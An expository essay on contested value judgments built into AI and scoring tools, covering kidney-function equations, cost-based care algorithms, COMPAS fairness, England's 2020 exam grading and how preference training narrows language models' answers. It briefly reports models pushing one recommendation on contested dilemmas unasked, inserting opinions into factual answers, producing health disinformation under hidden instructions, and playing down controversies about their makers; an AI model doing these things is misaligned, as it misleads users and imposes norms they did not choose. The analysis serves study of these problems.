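# Contested norms encoded in AI systems used in education, medicine and law

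## What it means for an AI tool to carry a contested norm

Schools, hospitals and law firms use AI tools to explain, advise and assess, for example by answering a pupil's homework questions, recommending the next step in a patient's treatment or setting out a client's legal options. Most of the tools' answers are simply right or wrong, but some depend on what a person considers good, fair or important, and well-informed people disagree about that. A tool that gives a single answer to such a question favors one view, even if nobody at the company that built it considered the question.

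*Large Language Models in K-12 Education* (Korver, Lazovich and Reda, 2026) compares chatbots' answers with the curriculum standards that US states write for their schools. One request was for help with homework on the secession crisis of 1860–61, when southern slave states left the United States and civil war followed. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, replied that the states left mainly over slavery and states' rights, and described southern fears of what Abraham Lincoln would do about slavery. A second model, which the researchers used to classify the texts, labelled this answer as treating slavery as the central cause. It gave Florida's standards the same label. It labelled New York's standards, which include regional economies and rival readings of the Constitution as well as slavery, as mixed. GPT-4's answer therefore matches Florida's official account better than New York's.

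When a patient in a psychiatric emergency does not agree to stay in hospital, the doctor has to decide whether to impose an involuntary hold, which may protect the patient from harm but overrides the patient's own decision. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put this case and 49 others to twelve language models and 25 American physicians. Both the models and the physicians split sharply on this case.

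In the legal case, a business has signed a contract and then finds a more profitable opportunity. It could break the contract, pay the other party enough to cover the loss, and still come out ahead. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that the duty to keep a contract amounted to a prediction that whoever breaks it will have to pay damages. Richard Posner, a later judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, called a contract "an option to perform or pay". The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that deliberate non-performance usurps the other party's autonomy, and that damages alone do not put this right. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked five models for advice on such a case, and the share of answers in favour of breach ranged from 3.9% for one model to 100% for another. Rizner reports in a shorter article under the same title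 that all five had calculated the same break-even price, about $2,001, so the disagreement probably did not come from the arithmetic.

### Norms, and the errors they resemble

A norm is a standard of what is good, right or important. A contested norm is one that informed people disagree about in ways that more facts would not settle. An embedded norm shapes a tool's output through the tool's design, training or instructions, whether or not anyone chose it.

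The clause about facts is the most important part of these definitions, and the three cases satisfy it to different degrees. The contract dispute satisfies it best, because Posner and Shiffrin could agree on every price and probability and still give opposite advice. In the case of the psychiatric hold, some of the disagreement may come from different estimates of how much danger the patient is in, which is a factual matter. The secession question satisfies the clause least, because the documents bear heavily on it. In its own declaration of its reasons, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in an article on Florida's history curriculum, Mississippi called its position "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". A tutor that left slavery out would be wrong, even if the omission were described as a perspective. People who accept the documents can still disagree about narrower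 questions, such as how much of a short answer the constitutional quarrel deserves or whose experience should come first.

Three other problems are easy to confuse with an embedded norm. A factual error is a false statement. Measurement error is the gap between a number and the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Demographic bias means that a tool works worse for some groups of people, or treats them worse, without a good reason. An embedded norm can be present when all three are absent. *AIriskEval-edu* (2026) is a dataset of school explanations that language models wrote while playing different teachers. One fourth-grade explanation correctly states that under the Third Amendment the US government cannot force people to keep soldiers in their homes in peacetime, but in the same sentence it calls the rule "an outdated restriction" that gets in the way of military logistics. The example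 is evidence that a correct statement can be accompanied by a value judgment, but because the teacher was simulated, it does not show how often real tutors make such judgments.

In practice, measurement error, demographic bias and embedded norms can overlap. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which an equation calculates from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces how values entered that equation. Doctors use the estimate because measuring kidney function directly is harder, and any difference between the two results is measurement error. Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the estimate for race, in two categories, Black and non-Black. The adjustment raised the estimate for Black patients, who could then be judged too healthy for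 a transplant even with a blood result that would have qualified someone else. Partly for that reason, major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment as demographically biased in 2020. Race had been included to make the equation more accurate, but whether to maximise accuracy, and how much of it to trade for fairer access to treatment, are questions about what matters, and the original answer to them was an embedded norm. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance against equity. Better data would have reduced the measurement error but would not have settled where that balance should lie.

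### Two kinds of tool

The kidney equation is a simple scoring tool. Scoring tools take a fixed list of inputs about a person or case and return a number or category, such as the chance that a patient has a certain disease, a pupil will drop out, or a defendant will miss a court date. People bring norms into these tools through a few necessary decisions, such as what the score should predict, which inputs count, at what score a doctor or court acts, and which definition of fairness the tool must meet. An outsider can list these decisions for a simple equation and dispute them one at a time.

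A large language model produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across a huge body of writing, then adjust it using people's example answers and rankings. A company that turns it into a tutor or a legal assistant usually adds its own instructions. Users can ask anything, so there is no single target or cut-off to inspect. The norm shows in what an answer puts first, what it omits, which adjectives it uses and what it recommends. Yu and colleagues give the case of a healthy fourteen-year-old boy, short but not unusually so, whose family might want growth hormone. GPT-4 has a default recommendation for him, and a doctor, an insurer or the boy's parents can instruct it to reason from their own point of view.

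### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued that values enter factual conclusions too, which would make even an accurate diagnosis no more value-free than help with history homework. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment. Few scientists would dispute his premise that no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. For moral reasons, anyone sensible demands more evidence for the claim about the drug.

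Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment within the scientific method, when they accept or reject a hypothesis. He did not rest his case on the familiar remarks that scientists choose topics according to their interests or are only human, since his opponents could place those influences outside the method.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong at this step inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the same risk arises much earlier, when scientists choose methods and describe and interpret data. Her best evidence comes from a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, which regulators relied on for years. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats' livers three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in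 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each reading of the same slides produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify what they saw, so they settled each finding by a majority of four votes. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which could harm public health. One who calls every such growth cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would have been of limited help, since the higher doses left other visible damage in the liver.

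The strongest reply to Rudner came soon after his paper, from Jeffrey (1956) in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey grants that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment but denies that scientists need to accept any, since their job is to assign probabilities. In his example, a man thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice on a lake will hold him. If skating is as good as a soaking is bad, weighting each outcome by its odds gives 4 − 1 = 3 for skating, against 0 for staying on the bank, so he should skate. If the soaking is five times worse, the sum is 4 − 5 = −1, and he should stay off. His belief about the ice is the same in both cases, so an expert on ice could report the odds and leave the decision to him.

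Jeffrey also thinks that the expert could not do the skater's part even if he wished to. The hypothesis that a vaccine is free of live polio virus does not specify who will receive it, and confidence high enough for inoculating pet monkeys may be too low for children. A general scientific law has so many uses that no single level of harm can be assigned to an error about it.

Rudner had anticipated a version of this. He wrote that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. His answer is incomplete as it stands, because it does not say what harm a small error in the reported figure would cause. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, for the practical reason that they have to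 put their results into a form others can use. Douglas's answer seems stronger. The votes on the borderline slides are already in the data before anybody calculates a probability from the rat study, and a regulator who receives the figure cannot remove them.

Jeffrey's division of labour works well for a scoring tool that shows a trustworthy probability to a professional who knows the patient and can decide what to do. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe a medical version, the "ordinary evidence model", in which doctors treat AI output like any other test result and supply the ethical judgment themselves. They reject it as insufficient because a doctor who cannot see how a system reached its output can hardly explain the benefits and risks to a patient, or answer for the decision afterwards. The division works even less well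 when a scoring tool displays only a category, such as "refer", because somebody has already weighed the possible errors against each other before the doctor sees the result.

It mostly fails for language-model tools, for two reasons. First, some of their answers involve choices with no probability to report, such as how prominent slavery should be in a paragraph on secession. Second, when these tools could stop at the facts, they tend not to. A legal assistant could give the client only the break-even price and both views of promising. But when Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose between the two treatments, about 99% of the models' responses still recommended one.

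### Why the output looks neutral

A lab report lists eGFR alongside other results, with no sign of the argument over race and accuracy. The vote of the seven pathologists likewise became a count in a table. A contested judgment can be just as hard to see in prose. In the Third Amendment example, the opinion comes right after a correct statement, and a fourth-grader has little reason to notice where the fact ends and the opinion begins.

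A model may also give the same answer each time to a question that divides physicians. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians. Yet eleven of the twelve models, when asked ten times, gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the cases. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. However, a patient who asks again will probably hear the same advice and may take the repetition for confirmation, even though a second doctor might well have disagreed.

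The advice also has no named author. A lawyer who reads Posner on breach of contract knows whose view it is and where to look for the opposing one, but a client who gets the same view from an AI legal assistant sees no sign that it is one side of a debate.

### Settled and open norms

A tool need not avoid norms altogether. Many are settled, because a law or a professional duty already determines what a teacher, doctor or lawyer in that place must do. The physicians who reviewed cases for Chandak and colleagues rejected 60 of 110 candidates, and one common reason was that the dilemma disappeared once they asked whether the patient was capable of deciding, or who had authority to decide for them. Where the law requires doctors to respect a competent adult's refusal, a clinical assistant that tells them to do so imposes no norm of its own. One case the reviewers kept involves a very premature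 baby with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all treatment to continue, and some of the clinicians think the burden on the child is disproportionate. Hospital policy and state law permit either course, so the norm is open, and a tool that always answers one way adds a rule that neither policy nor law supplies.

An authority can settle a norm that people still dispute. In 2026 the American Historical Association called a new US history course designed by the state of Florida "partial, distorted, and educationally unsound". An AI tutor that a Florida school buys to teach that course may still follow it, as the school's teachers would, because the state has the authority to set the course and its citizens know whom to hold responsible. The historians' objection is then a matter for the state. This reasoning does not extend to a chatbot open to the whole country, because Florida's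 decision does not bind people in New York.

It is settled law that a business that breaks an ordinary commercial contract will generally owe damages, so a legal assistant can state this as fact. But Posner and Shiffrin disagree about whether the business ought to break the contract.

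## How scoring tools set values through targets, inputs and thresholds

### Target: cost or illness

Before anyone can build a scoring tool, somebody has to decide what the score should predict. Many US health systems run care-management programs, which offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It used each patient's past insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much their care would cost over the coming year. The hospital in the study automatically considered patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%.

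The cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because they have less access to care. A low predicted cost may therefore mean that a patient is healthy or that she rarely gets to see a doctor.

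The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers gave healthier White patients' places to sicker Black patients who had missed the cut-off, until no further swap would have helped a sicker person. This raised the Black share of places from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the target had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained their own versions of the tool, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-ranked group if the target was total cost, and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company behind the algorithm then worked with them on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

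The original target, predicted cost, was a mistake if the program exists to help the sickest patients. But an insurer may run such a program to save money, and then predicted cost is a reasonable target. The costs that better care could avoid would be a more reasonable one, and the researchers also tested that target. Someone else might rank patients by how much they would gain from a nurse's help, which could leave out some of the very sickest. Even a count of chronic conditions ranks a patient with five mild conditions ahead of a patient with one severe condition.

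### Inputs: race in the kidney equation

The target of the eGFR equation was less contentious, since nearly everyone wanted the estimate to match directly measured kidney function, but people disagreed over one of the inputs.

The race term dates from 1999, when researchers used data from a trial of diets for kidney patients to build an equation that laboratories then adopted widely. The researchers found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than White participants of the same age, sex and measured kidney function. To correct for this, the standard form of the equation multiplied the estimate by 1.21 for Black patients. A 2009 successor, which drew on ten studies, used 1.159. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, point out that staff in the original trial assigned race by skin colour and that the researchers counted Hispanic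 and Asian participants as White. The researchers attributed the higher creatinine to Black people having more muscle on average, since muscle produces creatinine. The studies they cited had biased samples and measured muscle in unvalidated ways.

The 1.159 multiplier for Black patients could delay when they began to build up waiting time for a kidney. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up this time when their eGFR falls to 20 (millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). If the 2009 equation gave a patient 18 before the race term and the clinic had recorded her as Black, the laboratory reported 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and her waiting time didn't start until her kidneys got worse. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found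 that they reached the cut-off sooner if the calculation left race out.

The task force that recommended dropping race in 2021 came from the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology. Staff of the foundation describe its work in Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. The task force compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function, judging them on their consequences for care and how easily laboratories could adopt them, as well as on accuracy. The table shows the median errors of three equations, in the same units as eGFR, for a sample of 4,050 people whose kidney function researchers had also measured directly.

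| Equation (creatinine only) | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Some hospitals had deleted the multiplier, which gave the largest error for Black patients. The task force instead chose the refitted 2021 equation, which spreads the error over both groups but more than doubles the gap between the groups' errors, from 3.2 units to 7.6. Black patients had tended to look healthier than they were. With the 2021 equation they tend to look sicker than they are, which leads to earlier referral but also to some needless diagnoses. Doctors may now catch kidney disease late in everyone else. The choice between the equations is a case of inductive risk in which the two possible errors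 affect different people.

A second blood test eases the conflict. It measures cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter out. An equation that uses cystatin C and creatinine, but not race, gave estimates that were only 0.1 too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for the others. The task force asked for wider use of the cystatin C test, which was less common than the creatinine test.

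Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, thinks the task force was wrong. He argues that patients with the same measured kidney function should get the same care, and that the race term served this aim because researchers had derived it from measurements rather than from a theory about muscle. By the projection he cites, the 2021 equation removes a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults and makes 434,000 Black adults newly eligible for treatment. He would prefer separate equations for the two groups. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* gives a smaller total, estimating that somewhat more than 5 million adults change disease stage, most of them near the threshold for moderate disease. The equation also affects counts of severe disease. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration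 Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* reports that, in the US military health system, it raised the number of Black adults with an eGFR below 20 by 32.6% and lowered the number of other adults below that level by 28.4%.

Williams is right about the loss of accuracy, as the table shows. His argument is weaker when it moves from the accuracy of a group's average to what is best for a patient. Mohottige and colleagues report that the race term led to substantial overestimates in two groups of Europeans of African ancestry, and that the equations also performed poorly in several African countries. Williams replies that Africans have less muscle than Black Americans and that a formula has to suit the population it came from. He may well be right, but a doctor in Chicago whose patient grew up in Ghana must still decide which population the patient belongs to, and the equation has only two categories,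 "Black" and "non-Black".

Later evidence on transplants is encouraging but hard to interpret. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 2022. From January 2023, hospitals also had to search old records and credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the race term. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before and after the ban. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.39% to 30.19%. In a comparison of one year on each side of the ban, their chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list rose from 23.71% to 26.91%. But the chance for Asian candidates, to whom the race multiplier had never applied, rose by about as much, from 18.01% to 21.26%, so something else must have been improving access too. The waiting-time credits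 also began partway through the period, which makes it harder to isolate the ban's effect.

A national study of the credits gives better evidence because it tracked monthly transplant rates before and after January 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates gained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, and that 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study. The transplant rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.10 a month, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The rate for all other candidates had no significant jump or drop when the policy began and fell equally fast afterward, so the gain for Black candidates seems to have lasted.

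However, fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit, partly because old records were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) looked at 274 patients at a large Illinois hospital whom the transplant network had identified as candidates for credit. Only 109 got waiting time back. For 104 others, the staff could not find an old laboratory result that qualified, and nine had died. The transplant researcher Jesse Schold, whose work Glasgow (2026) describes in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, suspects that patients with better access to care also had better access to their old results. If so, the remedy shares a flaw with the cost-prediction algorithm, because it gave less help to people who had seen few doctors in the past.

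### Thresholds and the price of a false alarm

An eGFR of 20 is a decision threshold, the point at which a tool's output triggers an action. For a tool that reports a probability, the kind of weighing Jeffrey's skater did on the ice gives an exact formula for where to set the threshold.

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and the doctor can treat or not treat. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H the harm of treating someone who is well. Treatment then brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The doctor should treat if the benefit is larger, and the threshold p_t is the probability at which the two are equal:

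p_t × B = (1 − p_t) × H

Solving for p_t gives

p_t = H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating an ill patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the ratio is four to one, it is 20%. Conversely, a hospital that treats everyone above 10% is acting as if one missed case were as bad as nine needless treatments, even if nobody there has discussed the ratio.

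The same ratio decides which of two tests is better. Let TP be the number of true positives, the ill patients whom a test flags, and FP the number of false positives, the healthy patients whom it flags. Among n patients, acting on the test does TP × B of good and FP × H of harm. Dividing the difference by n × B expresses the result in units of one correctly treated patient. Since H/B equals p_t/(1 − p_t), this gives the formula for net benefit:

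net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients. Test A finds 80 true positives and 200 false positives. Test B finds 60 and 50.

| Threshold | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a false positive counts 1/9) | 0.080 − 0.200/9 = 0.058 | 0.060 − 0.050/9 = 0.054 |
| 20% (a false positive counts 1/4) | 0.080 − 0.200/4 = 0.030 | 0.060 − 0.050/4 = 0.048 |

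For the same patients, test A is better at a threshold of 10% and test B is better at 20%. Test A finds 20 more ill patients than test B but raises 150 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra ill patient found. Anyone who would accept more than 7.5 false alarms to find one more ill patient should choose A. The tests tie at a threshold of 1/(1 + 7.5), about 11.8%. Calling one test "more accurate" leaves out this judgment about false alarms, and so does a single summary score that weighs both errors equally.

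The ratio of harm to benefit should ideally come from the patient. Yu and colleagues describe how researchers try to measure such preferences with the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living in poorer health for certain and a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference, and those odds give the value the person puts on the poorer health. The procedure is slow, so researchers usually rely on averages from population surveys. A patient who dreads surgery far more than most people will then get the average person's threshold. Yu and colleagues also mention decision curve analysis, which does not require measuring anyone's preferences. It plots net benefit over a range of thresholds so that readers can see where each test does best. This is a fair way to publish a result, but a hospital that builds the test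 into its software still has to choose a threshold.

The same arithmetic applies in court, where the stakes are higher. When a judge uses a risk score, a false positive is a person who is treated more harshly but would not have reoffended, and a false negative is a person who is treated leniently and does reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. In the formula, ratios of 2.6 and 15 give thresholds of about 28% and 6%. A court that accepted the higher ratio would classify some defendants as high risk even though they had a more than 90% chance of not reoffending. Many people would find that intolerable, and they would be objecting to the ratio, since the probability might be correct.

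### Fairness criteria that exclude each other

Once a tool has a threshold, its mistakes may affect one group more than another. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

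Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, responded by comparing instead the defendants whom the tool rated high risk. About the same share of Black and White defendants in that group went on to reoffend, which statisticians call predictive parity. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool with a related standard, calibration, which requires that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of race. COMPAS also roughly met that standard.

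ProPublica, Northpointe and the three researchers had all described the data correctly. Chouldechova explains why with an identity that links four quantities within a group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. Then

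FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting people. Reoffenders make up a share p of the group, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every reoffender it flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of non-reoffenders.

In two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each, a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. The first group has a base rate of 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. For a PPV of 0.6, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 40%. The second group has a base rate of 20%, so 200 people reoffend and the tool flags 120 of them. It flags 200 people in total, including 80 of the 800 who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 10%. A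 high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one in the group with the higher base rate.

In the Broward County data, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. An imperfect tool can satisfy predictive parity and have equal error rates only if the base rates are equal. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk score among defendants who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

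Defenders of calibration point out that researchers in educational and psychological testing have long accepted it as a test for bias, so Northpointe's allies did not invent the standard to suit the product. They also argue that if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and a 40% risk for another, a judge would have to know the defendant's race to read the score, and a judge who ignored race would be too harsh on one of the groups. They add that a false positive rate describes a whole group and shifts with its base rate, so a difference between two groups does not prove that the tool treated any individual differently. One way to equalise the rates is to use a separate cut-off for each race, but then two defendants with the same risk may get different treatment because of their race. Another is to keep the predictive values equal and let the tool miss more reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova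 calculates that this second method would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

These are good reasons for a judge to want a calibrated score, but they matter less to a defendant who would not have reoffended. His concern is his own chance of being wrongly flagged, which in the invented example is 40% or 10% depending on his group. Chouldechova thinks it may be best, at least in some cases, to give up equal predictive values and balance the error rates. How much a wrong flag matters also depends on its consequences. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets more support, so a person wrongly flagged as high risk may receive help he did not need, while a person wrongly rated low risk goes without.

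Both sides also rely on the same records, which show who was caught rather than who offended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put the share of crimes the police solved at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If the police catch offenders in one group more often, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The tool could then appear perfectly calibrated while overstating that group's risk, much as the care-management algorithm predicted cost well but illness badly.

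### Standardisation: England's exam grades in 2020

Exam boards have to compare this year's pupils with last year's as well as with one another. In 2020 the pandemic closed England's schools and the government cancelled the summer exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. The estimates were generous. At A-level, the qualification that most university places depend on, they would have raised the share of grades at A or above from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%.

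The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, so for most pupils its algorithm used the teachers' rankings and ignored the grades the teachers had proposed. For each subject in each school, it started from the previous three years' results, adjusted them for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If this gave a class of 20 two As, six Bs and twelve lower grades, the pupil ranked third got a B, however good her work had been.

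Past results are a poor guide for small classes, so teachers' own grades counted in part or in full for those classes. Private schools have more small classes than state schools. The proportion of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives, although Ofqual had not set out to favour private schools.

Ofqual had good reason to keep grades consistent across years and schools. Employers and universities use grades to compare people who took their exams in different years, and a sudden jump would devalue the As of 2019. Some teachers are also more generous than others, so accepting every estimate would have penalised pupils whose teachers had been strict. Pupils objected that a grade is a judgment on one person's work, and that nobody should get a lower one because earlier pupils at the same school did badly. Exams normally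 meet both demands fairly well, because pupils earn their own marks and examiners then set the grade boundaries. Without exams, Ofqual had to decide which demand to prioritise. A school's past results improved the prediction for the average pupil, as the race term had improved the kidney estimate for the average patient, but they were least informative about pupils who differed from earlier pupils at the school.

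When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government abandoned the algorithm and let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The share of grades at A or above rose to about 38%. Ofqual brought the share back to roughly the 2019 level only in 2023, and the pupils who took their exams that year now compete for jobs with slightly older applicants who were graded more generously.

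## How training and instructions give a language model its default positions

A language model's default position is the side it takes on a contested question when nobody has told it which to take. This position comes from several rounds of training. The company that deploys the model, and then the user, can change its answers without retraining by adding instructions or documents, which is called steering.

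| Step | Who decides | What the end user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer | A general description at most |
| Example answers | Contractors, under the developer's guidelines | Almost nothing |
| Rankings and reward model | Raters, and the engineers who set how strongly the rankings count | Almost nothing |
| Written principles | The developer | The document, if the developer publishes it |
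| Hidden instructions | The company that deploys the tool | Usually nothing |
| Retrieved documents | The deploying company or its search provider | Citations, but not the sources that the search passed over |
| Prompt | The user | Everything |

### Contractors, raters and the majority answer

A language model picks up the views that are common in its training text, so the choice of text matters. OpenAI removed erotic material from GPT-4's training text, for example, but has not published the full details of how it trained the model. Yu and colleagues point out that OpenAI hired only about 40 people to write example answers and rank outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. These workers had a large influence, since raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

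The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much raters would like them. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a question has two defensible answers, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. The usual reward model sets the gap between the two scores at the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This records the split among the raters correctly. The exaggeration comes in the next step, when training seeks the highest reward. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the result. If β is the strength of the penalty, the fully trained model's odds of giving A are

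odds after training = odds before training × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the last term is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that initially gave A and B equally often will now give A about 98% of the time, and even one that initially preferred B by four to one will give A about 94% of the time. At a β of 0.01, B practically disappears, and with no penalty the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. Real training only approaches this mathematical optimum, but the formula may help explain why most of the models Chandak and colleagues tested so often repeated the same recommendation on cases that divide physicians.

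Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one of which controls how varied the answers are. At one setting, the model would give A 60% of the time. That would represent the raters better, but it would hardly help patients, since two people with the same illness could get opposite advice by chance. A single answer that explained both options would serve them better. Favouring the majority also helps filter out random error. Researchers think such error caused much of the disagreement in one common set of rankings, where raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons. But the formula treats a considered moral objection the same way as a careless click.

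Rankings also don't show whether a rater finds several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions based on local online debates. Three people judged each question, and each could accept any number of its three answers. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, so a system that kept only the top answer would have discarded others that most raters accepted. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and at that rate chance alone would produce a result of about 80%. The paper's example is more persuasive. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A reward model that keeps only one date loses an interpretation that many Malaysians would defend.

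### Principles, instructions and sources

Some developers also write down how they want a model to behave. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two such documents. Anthropic wants its model Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed", and OpenAI's rules forbid steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Users cannot easily check whether a model meets these standards. Finke and Casper report that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators.

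A default position can also change quickly. In July 2025 someone asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day a new version named low fertility instead, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*.

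The company deploying a model gives it instructions before the user's first message, and users normally don't see them. These instructions can override much of the model's training. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) cites an experiment in which hidden instructions led general-purpose models to produce health disinformation in 88 of 100 responses.

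Choosing the documents a model consults seems to have less influence on its positions, at least in one case. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every question Brookings asked, yet its answers to two political quizzes were left of centre. Many of the articles had little to do with the question, which may be why they had so little effect. A school that supplies its state's curriculum gives the model more relevant material.

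### The growth-hormone case

The fourteen-year-old boy described by Yu and colleagues has always been at the 10th percentile of height for his age. His bones are not developing late, and he has no mutation known to affect growth. In a test that stimulates growth hormone, his level peaked at 8, which is too low to count as normal in the United States, where the cutoff is 10, but normal in many other countries, where it is 7. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections and a risk of rare side effects, probably for little or no extra height, though the boy might think even two centimetres were worth it.

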